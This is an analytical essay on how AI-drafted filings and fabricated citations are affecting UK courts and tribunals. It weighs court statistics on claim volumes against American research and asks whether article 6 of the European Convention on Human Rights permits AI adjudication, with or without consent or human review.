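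Some of the worst recent examples came from professionals. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In a criminal case, a police officer asked Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge "weep". Lee added many more entries than the Bureau found over a similar period, but he covers the whole UK and includes mere suspicions, which may explain most of the gap.

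The courts in Lee's collection matter more for Lord Sales's proposal than the people involved do. Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries, the First-tier Tribunal 21%, the High Court 17% and the Upper Tribunal 16%. The county court, which would face the wave of small claims that Briggs predicts, accounts for 5%, or about five incidents since Lee began counting.

People who bring small claims surely use chatbots too, so the likelier explanation is that their mistakes leave no public record. Employment tribunals publish their judgments in an online register, but a district judge usually announces the result of a small claim at the hearing, and nobody publishes it. The tracker is therefore least informative about the kind of case that Lord Sales would give to AI. *Fake cases*, an article in Counsel, makes the general point that there may be more incidents that nobody identifies or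 reports. It also warns that judges who quote an invented case in full may help to spread it, because other litigants and AI systems will find it in a real judgment.

Even a complete list of fabricated citations would be a poor measure of how much AI-written material courts receive, because a chatbot that never invented a case could still write a forty-page claim about a broken fence. If AI systems stop making things up, as Briggs expects, Lee's monthly total will fall, but the number and length of AI-written documents may keep rising.

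### What a filing costs the court

Judges seldom record how long they spent on a document, so readers usually have to infer it from the history of the case. Mr Justice Kimblin (2026) gives one of the fuller histories in his High Court judgment of 18 May 2026 in *BEA, R (on the application of) v Staffordshire County Council*.

A mother without a lawyer had challenged the council's decision to place her son with his paternal aunt. One judge allowed part of the claim to go ahead, because the placement had run past a legal time limit and the council did not dispute that it was unregulated. After the placement ended, the council said the claim was academic, meaning that a ruling would make no practical difference. The mother replied in her written argument that "academicity" was not a proper reason to avoid the question.

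Kimblin had never read that word before that week, when he saw it twice. The other document also came from a litigant in person and had the same layout. He was concerned that the text was AI-generated, though he accepted that his concern "may be ill-founded", and said he could not have confidence in the legal research behind it. He declined to decide the legal question, dismissed the claim and made a civil restraint order, which restricts a person's freedom to make further applications or claims.

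Five judges dealt with this claim in the five months after the mother filed it, and a sixth had rejected an earlier one. Three of her applications were totally without merit. That is a lot of judicial time for one family, but it is hard to say how much of it AI caused. Some lay helpers were burdening judges long before ChatGPT, and Kimblin had the strong impression that the driving force here was a lay helper he called Mr R, whom other judges had already criticised.

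The case also shows how a cautious remark can become a stronger claim as people repeat it. Kimblin gave a 35% rise in his court's caseload in a year as part of his reasons for restraining the mother. Ben Rich, a barrister writing for 2 Hare Court (2026), discussed both remarks and concluded that there is "surely a connection" between AI and the growing volume of litigation. Rich may be right, but Kimblin did not connect the rise with AI in his judgment.

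Rich's stronger example is a recent tax case, *Rafique v HMRC*, in which the tribunal found that most of the cases the appellant relied on did not exist, did not support his argument or were out of date. A real case takes seconds to find, but someone who cannot find a case has to keep looking because the citation may only contain a typing error. Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff warns against AI-generated arguments after fake cases cited* describes the same problem in Scotland, where Sheriff Principal Nigel Ross issued a warning after a litigant cited fictitious cases in an appeal in a dispute with a property management firm.

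The length of AI-written documents can burden courts more than made-up material does. In *Will AI Replace Lawyers?*, Lee discusses a 300-page skeleton argument written with ChatGPT. A skeleton argument is meant to summarise a party's case, and the Court of Appeal normally limits it to 25 pages. At two minutes a page, a judge would need ten hours to read 300 pages, before checking any references or hearing from the other side. In that time the judge could hear about ten small claims. This is an extreme example, and nobody knows how common documents of even a quarter that length have become.

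AI can also make things worse for people with good claims. An employment tribunal upheld 21 complaints of discrimination and harassment by a claimant known as CX and awarded £53,782.86. CX then sent the tribunal four documents and asked it to reconsider the award, but the judge refused. The Law Gazette reported that she thought AI had apparently written the documents, and that they would have been easier to follow if CX had written "using their own words".

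A second Law Gazette report describes another claimant, who used ChatGPT for her witness statement and written arguments. The documents seemed to address the right issues, but she was vague and could not explain her case when the judge asked about it, and the judge felt that she did not understand it. Before AI, a muddled claim usually looked muddled from the first page, so a judge could ask for clarification early. If the claim is fluently written, the confusion may not show until the hearing, when both sides have already spent months preparing.

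### The claims that deserved to be brought

A judge who reads a clear two-page claim has no reason to ask whether AI wrote it. Judges therefore learn about AI mainly from people who use it badly, so they are bound to think AI-written documents are worse than they are. Briggs and Sharp both said that AI could improve access to justice, and there are some examples of this.

In one case, reported by Rose (2026) in *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*, an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training used AI to bring a claim against the energy company SSE and won. SSE had tried to charge him for a defunct electricity meter. A large company can usually count on customers not hiring a solicitor to argue about a meter.

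A south London tenant called David did even better when his landlord wanted another £17.92 a month for a one-bedroom flat. David looked up similar flats on Zoopla and had an AI system draft his challenge and help assemble the evidence. The tribunal rejected the increase and cut his existing rent by about $279 a month, or roughly £210, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court*. It would not have made sense for him to pay a lawyer to dispute £17.92 a month. New legislation in 2026 had also removed the risk that the tribunal would raise his rent instead, so AI would not be the only cause of a rise in challenges like his.

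The High Court has accepted that AI can be a reasonable expense for people without lawyers. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the court let successful litigants in person recover the £1,488 they had spent on a subscription to such a tool. The subscription cost far less than a lawyer in the High Court, but it cost more than the decorator's invoice and was not the free justice Briggs had in mind.

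These stories are biased too, because a student who beats an energy giant is more likely to make the news than one who loses. The larger studies come from the United States and are less encouraging. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in federal civil cases, found no evidence that they had become more likely to win. Courts were more likely to dismiss the complaints that the researchers flagged as AI-written, and those cases ended earlier. Joshua Levy, co-author of a paper on AI and federal court filings, told MLex that it is still "very, very, very rare" for such litigants to win (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

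American federal courts hear bigger and more technical cases than the small claims track in Leeds, and a person without a lawyer can easily lose there on procedure. The researchers could only flag complaints that looked AI-written, so they may have missed the better ones. A win rate also leaves out people who never needed to sue because the other side paid after a well-written letter.

A falling win rate would not prove that AI had failed to help, either. Suppose 1,000 people a year bring a type of claim without a lawyer and 10% of them win. AI then raises the number to 1,500, and the win rate drops to 8% because some of the newcomers have weak cases. The number of winners still rises from 100 to 120, and those 20 extra people had good claims and would otherwise have got nothing. But the courts also have 480 more losing claims to deal with, and the other side has to answer them.

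## What court statistics show about the number of claims

The county court received 571,250 claims in April to June 2026, the most in any quarter since the series began in 2009. The Ministry of Justice thinks the likely cause is companies that run private car parks, which were suing drivers long before people could use chatbots to help with claims. The record may therefore not support the judges who warn of a flood of AI-written claims.

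### A record in the county court

The yearly figures below up to 2024 come from the Ministry of Justice's *Civil courts* (2025), a series that starts in 2000. The 2025 figures come from the ministry's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

| Year | Claims | Defended claims | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,029,000 | 299,000 | 65,000 |
| 2020 | 1,296,000 | 250,000 | 45,000 |
| 2021 | 1,582,000 | 276,000 | 54,000 |
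| 2022 | 1,539,000 | 250,000 | 54,000 |
| 2023 | 1,715,000 | 261,000 | 53,000 |
| 2024 | 1,731,000 | 260,000 | 49,000 |
| 2025 | 1,938,000 | 279,000 | 54,000 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Three years later the county court was receiving 26% more claims. Much of the increase was a recovery from the pandemic, since the court had received over two million claims a year from 2017 to 2019. If the second half of 2026 is like the first, the year's total will be about 2.2 million, just above the previous high of 2.1 million in 2006.

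Defended claims, which take up more of judges' time, rose by 12% between 2022 and 2025, and trials hardly rose at all.

The parking explanation fits the size of the new claims. Legal Futures reported 245,000 claims for less than £500 in April to June 2026, 21% more than a year earlier. That rise of about 42,000 made up roughly three-quarters of the whole increase. A company with thousands of unpaid parking charges presumably already has software to fill in its claim forms, so a chatbot would add little.

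Drivers can also ask a chatbot how to dispute a parking charge, but the yearly figures show no clear sign of this. Defendants contested 16% of claims in 2022 and 14% in 2025, though growth in parking claims may have lowered the share if drivers tend to ignore them. The latest figures may reflect a change. Defended claims rose by 15% in the year to spring 2026, to 82,000, according to the Law Gazette, while all claims rose by 11%. In July, HMCTS (2026), the courts service, counted 29,352 defences, 12% more than a year earlier, while claims rose by 6%. If AI is adding to judges' work in the county court, the effect may show up in the number of defences.

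Lord Briggs's forecast was about claimants without lawyers, who are a fairly small group in the county court. In October to December 2025, both sides had lawyers in 39% of defended claims, only the claimant had one in 41%, only the defendant had one in 3%, and neither side had one in the remaining 17%. So about 20% of claimants in these cases had no lawyer, compared with 58% of defendants. These figures suggest that chatbots could help far more people answer claims than bring them, though one quarter cannot establish a trend.

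Waiting times fell for most of the period in which claims were rising. The median small claim took 39 weeks to reach trial in July to September 2025, nearly six weeks less than a year before, according to Legal Futures' *"Tide is turning" as county court delays continue to fall*. The median fell to 36.1 weeks at the end of that year. It then rose to 37.6 weeks in early 2026, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026), and to 41 weeks in the spring. The ministry has published medians only since 2022, but its published means go back further. The mean wait was 48.5 weeks in spring 2026, about nine weeks longer than at the end of 2019.

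Shorter waits do not prove that the courts became more efficient, because some of the improvement might be due to simpler money claims replacing complicated ones, as the Law Gazette noted. Compulsory mediation has also grown quickly. Monthly HMCTS figures show that mediators handled about 25,000 small claims in April to June 2026, up from 14,000 in the same months of 2025, and settled about 2,100 more than in that earlier period. That may help explain why the number of trials fell by 10% while defences rose. Trials also lag well behind claims. A small claim that reached trial in June 2026 had typically begun the previous summer, so the extra defences of mid-2026 will mostly reach judges in 2027.

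The judicial review figures seem closer to what judges describe. The High Court received 1,328 applications in April to June 2026, 42% more than a year earlier and the most since the end of 2012. Mark Evans, president of the Law Society, pointed to education, housing and homelessness cases, according to Solicitors Journal's *Judicial review claims rise significantly* (2026). People with serious problems in these areas may well have no lawyer. But councils' budgets and waiting lists could explain the same rise without AI.

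Among the 2025 applications that had reached the permission stage, where a judge decides whether a case can go ahead, judges found 13% to be totally without merit. If AI were mainly producing hopeless challenges, that percentage should rise.

### Employment tribunals and benefit appeals

The strongest evidence for a flood of claims comes from employment tribunals. They received 14,000 single claims (claims by one worker) in April to June 2026, 28% more than a year before, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). They closed only 6,100, and 70,000 were still open at the end of June, a rise of 51% and the highest number in the series. These figures cover England, Wales and Scotland.

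The longer record is less alarming. In the table, receipts up to 2023 come from the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunals* (2024) and disposals from its *Access to justice* (2026). *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow* (Harris, 2026) gives the ministry's figure for receipts in the latest year.

| Year to March | Single claims received | Single claims disposed of |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 71,000 | 65,000 |
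| 2013 | 55,000 | 56,000 |
| 2015 | 16,000 | 19,000 |
| 2020 | 40,000 | 28,000 |
| 2023 | 31,000 | 32,000 |
| 2026 | 50,000 | 26,000 |

In 2009/10 tribunals received far more single claims than they do now, and disposed of about two and a half times as many. Since 2022/23 receipts have risen by around 60% while disposals have fallen by almost a fifth. In 2025/26 the tribunals received nearly 24,000 more single claims than they disposed of. The rise in claims is the larger part of the problem, but lower output also contributes. If the tribunals had disposed of as many claims as in 2022/23, the gap would have been about 17,500, so lower output accounts for roughly a quarter of the actual gap. If receipts had stayed at the 2024/25 level of around 36,000, the queue would still have grown by almost 10,000.

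The comparison with 2010 is a little unfair, because a discrimination claim takes much longer to hear than a dispute over a week's wages, and the mix of claims seems to be getting more complex. Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales* puts 41% of individual cases brought by workers in July to September 2025 in its "open track", which covers the more complex disputes. That share rose in every quarter the bulletin covers.

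Benefit appeals, which fall within the welfare decisions Lord Sales discussed, rose even faster. The First-tier Tribunal received 46,000 in April to June 2026, up 55% on the year, and its open cases rose by 63% to 129,000. Claimants won 60% of the cases that reached a hearing, the same proportion as a year earlier. The average case took 37 weeks, so most of those decisions were about appeals from before the surge, and the unchanged success rate does not show that the new appeals are as good as the old ones.

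Immigration and asylum appeals, by contrast, fell by 21%. They had risen steeply from late 2023, when the Home Office was working through a backlog of old asylum claims. People can appeal only after an official has made a decision, so when a department speeds up its decisions, appeals will rise whether or not anyone uses AI. Counting benefit appeals per thousand refusals would correct for this.

### Other reasons for the rise

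Changes in the law can move claim numbers quickly. When the government introduced employment tribunal fees in 2013, single claims fell by 70% between 2012/13 and 2014/15. Single claims rose by 64% in the year the Supreme Court struck the fees down. No change in the law had such an obvious effect in 2025. The Employment Rights Act 2025 gives workers new rights, but Harris described the surge in claims that lawyers expect from it as still to come. The Act also extends the time limit for tribunal claims from three months to six, but this could not take effect before October 2026, so it cannot explain a rise that was well under way by March.

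Time limits explain one large rise in county court claims that could easily be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025) recorded a 120% increase in damages claims other than personal injury claims in April to June 2025. The ministry attributed this growth to a procedure for small road accident claims that began in May 2021. People normally have three years to sue over an injury, so from June 2024 those who had not settled began filing claims to avoid running out of time.

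The job market probably affects the number of employment tribunal claims. Single claims rose by 14% in 2009/10, after the financial crisis, presumably because more people had lost their jobs. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would have to allow for the number of dismissals and redundancies, which the tribunal figures do not include.

Legal aid cuts are a weaker explanation for a recent surge. Total legal aid spending fell from £2.1 billion in 2009/10 to £1.6 billion in 2016/17, then rose to £2.2 billion in 2024/25 before dropping to £1.9 billion the next year. These totals include criminal cases and are not adjusted for inflation, so they are a rough guide at best. But the long decline came too early to explain why claims jumped in 2025. It may have left more people without advice, making them more likely to use a chatbot once one was available.

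The rise in claims is probably real, but changes in recording affect its measured size. DAC Beachcroft (2026) compared single claims in January to March 2026 with the number first published for the same quarter of 2025 and found a 36% increase. Solicitor News' *Employment tribunal cases rise sharply as backlog reaches 531,000* (2026) reported a 50% increase on the ministry's revised figures. The ministry had merged data from two case management systems, and it estimates that the number of open cases may still be about 3% too high.

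Early counts of recent disposals tend to be too low. In June, HMCTS (2026) counted 1,835 employment tribunal disposals for April, including single claims and the lead cases in group claims. By September, its count for April had risen 21% to 2,223. HMCTS lists late reporting among the reasons for such revisions and recommends the official quarterly statistics for most purposes. The 6% fall in disposals reported for April to June may therefore shrink or disappear as late entries arrive.

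At a March 2026 meeting, Barry Clarke, president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, said there was no obvious explanation for the increase in claims received, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). He said judges thought AI might be making claims more complex, but called this view anecdotal.

Part of the rise also begins before anyone drafts a tribunal claim. A worker normally has to notify Acas, the conciliation service, first by filling in a short form. Individual cases at this stage rose by 40% between July 2023 and September 2025. Because the form is short, chatbots' skill at writing legal documents cannot explain many of those notifications. Workers might be notifying Acas because a chatbot has told them that they were treated unfairly and what to do next.

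### How to find the effect of AI

A good test would compare claims that a chatbot makes much easier to bring with claims it barely affects, before and after November 2022. Suppose discrimination claims by workers without lawyers rose by 40%, while similar claims by workers with union lawyers rose by 10%. The 30-percentage-point difference would be a first estimate of AI's effect, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

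The published figures are too crude to measure AI's effect on the number of claims. Single employment claims rose by 28% in the year to spring 2026, while multiple claims, in which groups of workers sue the same employer, fell by 19%. The 47-percentage-point difference is not a credible estimate of that effect, because a dispute with one large employer can double or halve the number of multiple claims.

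The most useful statistics would show who had a lawyer, but the ministry has suspended its employment tribunal data on representation because of problems in moving to a new case management system. The move began in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, so the data is missing for the years in question.

The United States has better data. In *The New Pro Se*, Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases from the financial years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT, 11.3% of plaintiffs had no lawyer. Afterwards that share averaged 16.9%, and it reached 22.3% in the last quarter studied. The average number of cases brought without a lawyer rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while the number brought by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by 3%.

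Cohen-Sasson then fitted a trend to the earlier years and checked whether the later ones departed from it. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers had been almost flat, but after ChatGPT appeared it began rising by about three percentage points a year, with no clear initial jump. By the end it was roughly eight points above the earlier trend. A gradual rise is consistent with people slowly discovering that chatbots could write legal documents. But many other things also changed gradually after 2022, and this method cannot separate their effects from that of chatbots.

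The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 7.4 percentage points in civil rights cases, but it fell in social security and immigration cases. It barely changed in intellectual property cases, which are technical enough to deter most amateurs. AI alone doesn't easily explain the falls, because a chatbot can write a complaint about benefits as readily as one about civil rights. Cohen-Sasson suggests that differences in the stakes and in the availability of lawyers may explain the variation.

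In the second half of the study, Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI writing in 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, taken from the two categories with the largest increases. Each complaint was scored on three features typical of AI writing: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words, and a varied vocabulary. Some human writers also score highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the proportion of high scores from before ChatGPT. That left 13.9% of the later complaints in free prose, compared with 4.3% of those on standard court forms, which have less room for AI-written prose. The difference is some reassurance that the method detects AI rather than a general change in how people write.

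These percentages are too small to explain the surge on their own. The number of cases rose from 4,152 to 6,423, so about 35% of the later cases were above the old average. The comparison is rough because the two calculations cover different sets of cases. Still, either the test misses most AI-assisted complaints, or something besides AI brought many of the new plaintiffs to court. It is quite possible that the test misses most of them, since people may edit the text or only ask AI for advice.

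Most of the flagged complaints did not come from habitual litigants. About 79% came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the other complaints. The newcomers also do not seem to be mainly the poorest, since the share of plaintiffs without lawyers who had their court fees waived fell from 42% to 36%.

Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61% of the flagged complaints and 54% of the others. The evidence on who won is much weaker, because only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side. The plaintiff won three of those (6.4%), compared with 8.4% of the unflagged cases that ended in such a judgment. Many recent cases were still open, and weak claims tend to end early, which may make the newer complaints look worse than they are.

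The American figures may not apply to English courts, but a researcher with access to employment tribunal claim forms could run much the same analysis in England. The tribunals hold thousands of these forms from before and after 2022.

### What the courts do not measure

Even a perfect count of AI-written claims would not show whether AI had helped the people who brought them. Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University reviewed the evidence on AI in administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity. She found plenty of evidence on efficiency but very little on whether AI helps people to get justice, according to Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*. Only seven of the 45 AI tools she focused on had any public evaluation data. Many of the others came with claims about saving time or pleasing users, but no published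 method to support them.

This gap affects both sides of the argument about Lord Sales's proposal. If a court tried AI adjudication and measured only speed, it could call it a success when cases closed twice as fast, even if more people lost claims they should have won. Judges who regard AI-written claims as a burden also have no figure for how many people recovered money they were owed because of those claims.

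Sargeant also analysed more than 3,800 questions that over 1,000 people had asked a legal tool built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. About 70% contained no facts about the person's situation. If the decorator asked only "Can I sue a customer who won't pay?", a chatbot could explain the general law but could not know about the damp plaster or the homeowner's text telling her to paint over it. Newer systems are better at asking for such details, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that a fluent claim will be well founded.

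### Numbers, length and applications

Whether there is a "flood" in the first sense, meaning more claims, depends on the court. The county court is certainly receiving more claims, but parking companies explain the increase better than litigants in person using chatbots do. The tsunami of small claims that Lord Briggs predicted had not appeared in the official figures by mid-2026. The figures for employment tribunals and judicial review fit his prediction better, and the American study makes it reasonable to suspect that AI accounts for some of the rise in both, though nobody knows how much.

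Official statistics do not record the length of claims, and the closest thing to a measurement again comes from the United States. Among free-prose complaints filed there after ChatGPT's release, those flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Britain's employment tribunals have acted without such data. Joint guidance in force since June 2026 warns that AI-generated submissions in applications for interim relief, a temporary order made before the full hearing, are often too long or unfocused, and it lets tribunals limit how much they will consider.

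Applications within a claim are just as hard to count, because the ministry's civil bulletin gives no general total for them. Susan Walker, president of the employment tribunals in Scotland, told the March meeting that her tribunals were receiving a high volume of correspondence, mostly from people without lawyers and often written with AI. If that is typical, AI-written correspondence could be taking up a lot of tribunals' time without increasing the number of claims in the statistics.

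## Whether human-rights law allows an AI to decide a case

The main legal obstacle to ministers handing waiting tribunal cases to an AI system is article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which UK courts apply under the Human Rights Act 1998. It entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights has never ruled on an AI judge, but its decisions suggest that AI adjudication would probably be lawful if the parties freely agreed to it, or if the loser could have a human judge decide the case again. It would be hard to defend if neither condition were met.

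Article 6 applies to the assessment of damages but not to tax, asylum or deportation, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024). A badly designed AI judge could therefore breach article 6 in a dispute over a £900 invoice but not in a deportation appeal. Other laws protect people who face deportation, but the scope of article 6 is a poor guide to which cases matter most.

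### What article 6 requires of a judge

A "tribunal" does not have to be a conventional court. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), a case about two athletes, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that a tribunal can be a body set up to decide a limited range of issues, as long as it offers the right guarantees. The Court of Arbitration for Sport qualified even though it belongs to a private foundation. The European Court's summary of the case law, *Article 6 Arbitration* (2025), explains that it qualified because it could decide every question of fact and law in the dispute, applied legal rules and followed a set procedure, a description that an AI system could also meet.

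Another Strasbourg judgment is less helpful to supporters of AI adjudication. In 2020 the court's Grand Chamber ruled on irregular judicial appointments in Iceland and said that a tribunal by its nature consists of judges chosen for their technical competence and moral integrity. Researchers can test the competence of an AI system, but it isn't obvious what moral integrity would mean for one. The Grand Chamber was thinking about political favouritism and had no reason to consider machines, so a future court could read the passage as ruling out AI judges or as leaving the question open.

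"Established by law" is the easiest requirement to meet, because Parliament could pass an Act. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, said these words give people some threshold protection, but assumed that some legislatures would eventually approve a role for machines.

A tribunal's independence depends mostly on who controls it. An older edition of the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* lists four criteria: how the members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the body appears independent. Members must also not take instructions, which is a problem for an AI system because it works by following them. Suppose the Ministry of Justice buys a system on a two-year contract, and the supplier updates the model every few months. The ministry can decline to renew the contract, and the supplier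 can change how the system decides cases without anyone noticing. Nobody would call a human judge independent if the ministry could replace or retrain her on those terms.

In 2020 the court objected to a comparable arrangement in Turkish football, where the federation's board had wide powers over the committee that decided disputes between clubs and players. The committee's members also served the same term as the board. A court service could avoid this problem by letting judges choose the AI system, keeping one version in use for a fixed period, and publishing the system's instructions.

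An AI system has no personal ties to the parties, but it may still not be impartial, because it may treat some groups of people worse than others, and its maker may be a party to the case. If a customer sues a software company over a £300 subscription, that company's model should not decide the case. Human judges step aside when they have a connection with one of the parties, so the courts would need a human or a rival company's system for such cases.

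A tribunal must also give reasons. In *Jiitee Työt Oy v. Finland* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights explained that a tribunal must properly examine the parties' evidence and arguments and specifically answer any point that could decide the case. The decorator's text message warning the homeowner about damp plaster is such a point. Whether a human or an AI system wrote the judgment, it would be open to challenge if it ignored the message.

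Vos pointed out that AI systems can write equally compelling reasons for opposite results, so good reasons are weak evidence that the system considered the case properly. But human judges sometimes decide first and find their reasons afterwards, and article 6 does not require proof of a judge's actual thinking. A complete set of AI reasons would therefore probably satisfy it. A judge reviewing the decision would still be wise to start with the evidence and read the reasons last.

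AI would clearly help with one part of article 6, the right to a decision within a reasonable time. But the Strasbourg court usually finds a breach only after years of delay, so a 41-week wait for a small claims trial is unlikely to breach the article.

Vos thinks an AI system probably cannot be an independent and impartial tribunal. He argued that training dictates a machine's answers, but accepted that upbringing and education shape human judges too. He put more weight on a machine's inability to feel mercy or sympathy. People may well value those qualities in a judge, but there is little support for reading article 6 to require them. The criteria for independence concern pressure and control, and a judge with no sympathy for anybody could satisfy all of them.

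If AI can never be independent and impartial, as his reading implies, a human judge who relies on AI assistance might also breach article 6. He noticed this awkward consequence himself. Vos says he can see both sides of the argument.

### Giving up the right to a human judge

If both parties agree to AI adjudication, the system may not need to meet article 6 by itself, because people can waive some of the article's protection. Most of the decisions on waiver come from arbitration. A waiver must be free, lawful and unequivocal, with safeguards that match the importance of the right, and the right must be one that people can waive.

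Parties to a dispute can give up quite a lot of their fair-trial rights. In *Suovaniemi and Others v. Finland* (1999), Osmo Suovaniemi and his family had gone to arbitration to claim 750 million Finnish marks from a bank. The bank's chosen arbitrator had earlier advised another company when it tried to end a joint venture against Suovaniemi's wishes. The family objected, then agreed to let the arbitrator stay. They lost by two votes to one and asked the courts to quash the result. The European Court of Human Rights held that they had validly given up their right to an impartial judge, partly because they had a lawyer throughout.

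*Jiitee Työt* was about the right to reasons. Two Finnish companies with a dispute over repairs to rail tunnels told their arbitrator that he need not give reasons for his decision. He emailed them afterwards to check, and neither asked for them. He then ordered one company to pay the other about €330,000 plus legal costs, without saying why. The losing company complained to the European Court of Human Rights, where all seven judges found no breach.

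These decisions considerably strengthen Lord Sales's argument. If companies can accept an arbitrator whose impartiality is in doubt, or one who gives no reasons, it is hard to see why they could not accept an AI system that has no connection with either side and explains its decision.

But both decisions concerned private arbitration. In *Suovaniemi* the European Court of Human Rights expressly left open whether anyone could waive the right to an impartial judge in an ordinary court, and it left the question open again in 2021. People can validly waive a public hearing in an ordinary court. An AI system that decided small claims within the county court would be part of an ordinary court, and no Strasbourg decision establishes that consent would be enough. Hilborne reported Lord Sales as saying that waiver has a "recognised place" in the case law. He was right, but most of the decisions come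 from outside the courts he had in mind.

*Mutu and Pechstein* is the best guide to when consent is free. Claudia Pechstein, a speed skater, could compete professionally only if she accepted arbitration under her federation's rules. The European Court of Human Rights held that she had not agreed freely, because the alternative was to stop earning her living from the sport at that level. Adrian Mutu, a footballer in a dispute with Chelsea, argued that players have little bargaining power against a rich club. The court accepted that the club might have been in a stronger position, but it treated his choice as free because he had not shown that other clubs would have refused to sign him without an arbitration clause. It also found that he had not given up his right to impartial arbitrators, because he had objected to one of them at the time.

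By this standard, having to wait a year for a judge would not usually make consent unfree. The decorator would dislike waiting that long for £900, but she could keep working while she waited. Someone who has lost their benefits and cannot pay the rent is much closer to Pechstein's position.

A further problem arises when people accept an AI decision because of pressure from court delays. Article 6 requires the state to provide a hearing within a reasonable time. If ministers let the wait for a human judge grow to three years and then offered an AI decision the same afternoon, they would be asking people to give up one part of article 6 to get another, and consent on those terms should not count. One solution would be to offer AI adjudication only while the wait for a judge stays below a fixed limit, which would also remove the temptation to let that wait grow.

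Informed consent may be harder to arrange than free consent. Suovaniemi had a lawyer and the tunnel company had two, but litigants in person have none. They would need a substitute for a lawyer's advice, such as a plain account of how often the system gets similar cases wrong and a week to change their minds. The arbitrator in the tunnel case set a good example by asking the parties after their dispute had begun and then checking again.

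The decorator has the same right to a judge as the homeowner, so her consent alone is not enough. If he refuses, using AI may be lawful only if a human court can review the decision.

### How much a human court has to review

Under Strasbourg case law, a body that does not meet article 6 can make the first decision if a court with "full jurisdiction" can review that decision. Despite its name, full jurisdiction does not always require the court to hear the whole case again. How much the court must be able to reconsider depends on the kind of decision.

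John Bryan, a farmer in Cheshire, put up two brick buildings without planning permission. The council ordered him to demolish them, and a planning inspector rejected his appeal. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that the inspector was not independent, because a minister could take the case away from him at any time. (A minister who could switch off an AI judge mid-case would create much the same problem.) But the Strasbourg court held that the High Court's review of lawfulness was enough for a fair hearing, because the inspector had followed a fair procedure, the decision called for specialist planning judgment, and Bryan no longer disputed the basic facts by the time he reached the High Court.

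The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, extended this approach to welfare in *Runa Begum v Tower Hamlets* (2003). A homeless woman had refused a flat offered by the council, saying the area was dangerous. A council employee decided that the flat was suitable, and the county court could consider only points of law. The Lords accepted this arrangement even though the employee was plainly not independent. The employee had to settle some disputed facts, but only as part of a broader judgment about local conditions and the housing available.

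The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006). An asylum seeker had applied late for housing benefit and said she had not received the council's letters. A board of three councillors did not believe her. The court found a breach of article 6 because the board had decided a simple question of fact that needed no special expertise, its members belonged to the council that was refusing to pay, and the High Court could not hear her evidence and decide for itself whether she was telling the truth.

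A judge reviewing a planning decision can read the inspector's report and ask whether a sensible person could have balanced the farmer's needs against the look of the countryside in that way. Whether Tsfayo received a letter is a question of fact, with no such balance to examine. A judge who has not heard her testify can ask only whether disbelieving her was irrational, which it hardly ever is.

The distinction is not a firm rule. In *Ali v United Kingdom* (2015), a homeless woman said she had never received a letter warning her what would happen if she refused a flat. A council officer did not believe her, and no court could rehear the point. The Strasbourg court still found no breach, largely because the question arose in a welfare scheme that had to deal with many people economically. A government defending AI decisions about welfare would certainly rely on that case.

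These decisions are a problem for anyone who wants AI to decide simple cases. Article 6 is most likely to require a full human rehearing in short disputes about one fact, which are the cases that seem ideal for AI. Planning appeals need only a light review, but they are seldom simple.

Even in planning, the comparison with AI is imperfect. Courts defer to planning inspectors and housing officers partly because these officials have experience and partly because they apply policies for which elected politicians are accountable. An AI system might acquire something like that experience, but it would be harder to argue that a court should defer to it on democratic grounds unless ministers or councils had set the policy it applied.

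In his 2025 lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales discussed how far the methods of judicial review suit the scrutiny of AI and how they will need to adapt, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making in government*. That is a reason to be careful about relying on judicial review in its current form as the main safeguard.

This route is poorly suited to low-value civil disputes. In *Runa Begum*, Lord Hoffmann gave disputes over private rights as a standard example of what judges rather than administrators should decide. The decorator's claim is such a dispute. If the homeowner does not consent, the safest course would be to allow the losing party a complete rehearing before a district judge.

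### A disputed benefit overpayment

In a hypothetical case, the Department for Work and Pensions wants £1,400 back from a man who receives Carer's Allowance. It says he failed to report that his wages had gone above the earnings limit. For this benefit, the department can normally recover the money only if he gave wrong information or failed to disclose something relevant. He says he phoned in March and told them, but the department has no record of the call.

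| How AI is used | Does it satisfy article 6? | New legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the official, with a human tribunal to rehear the case | Yes | Probably not |
| Replaces the tribunal, with an appeal on points of law only | Doubtful | Yes |
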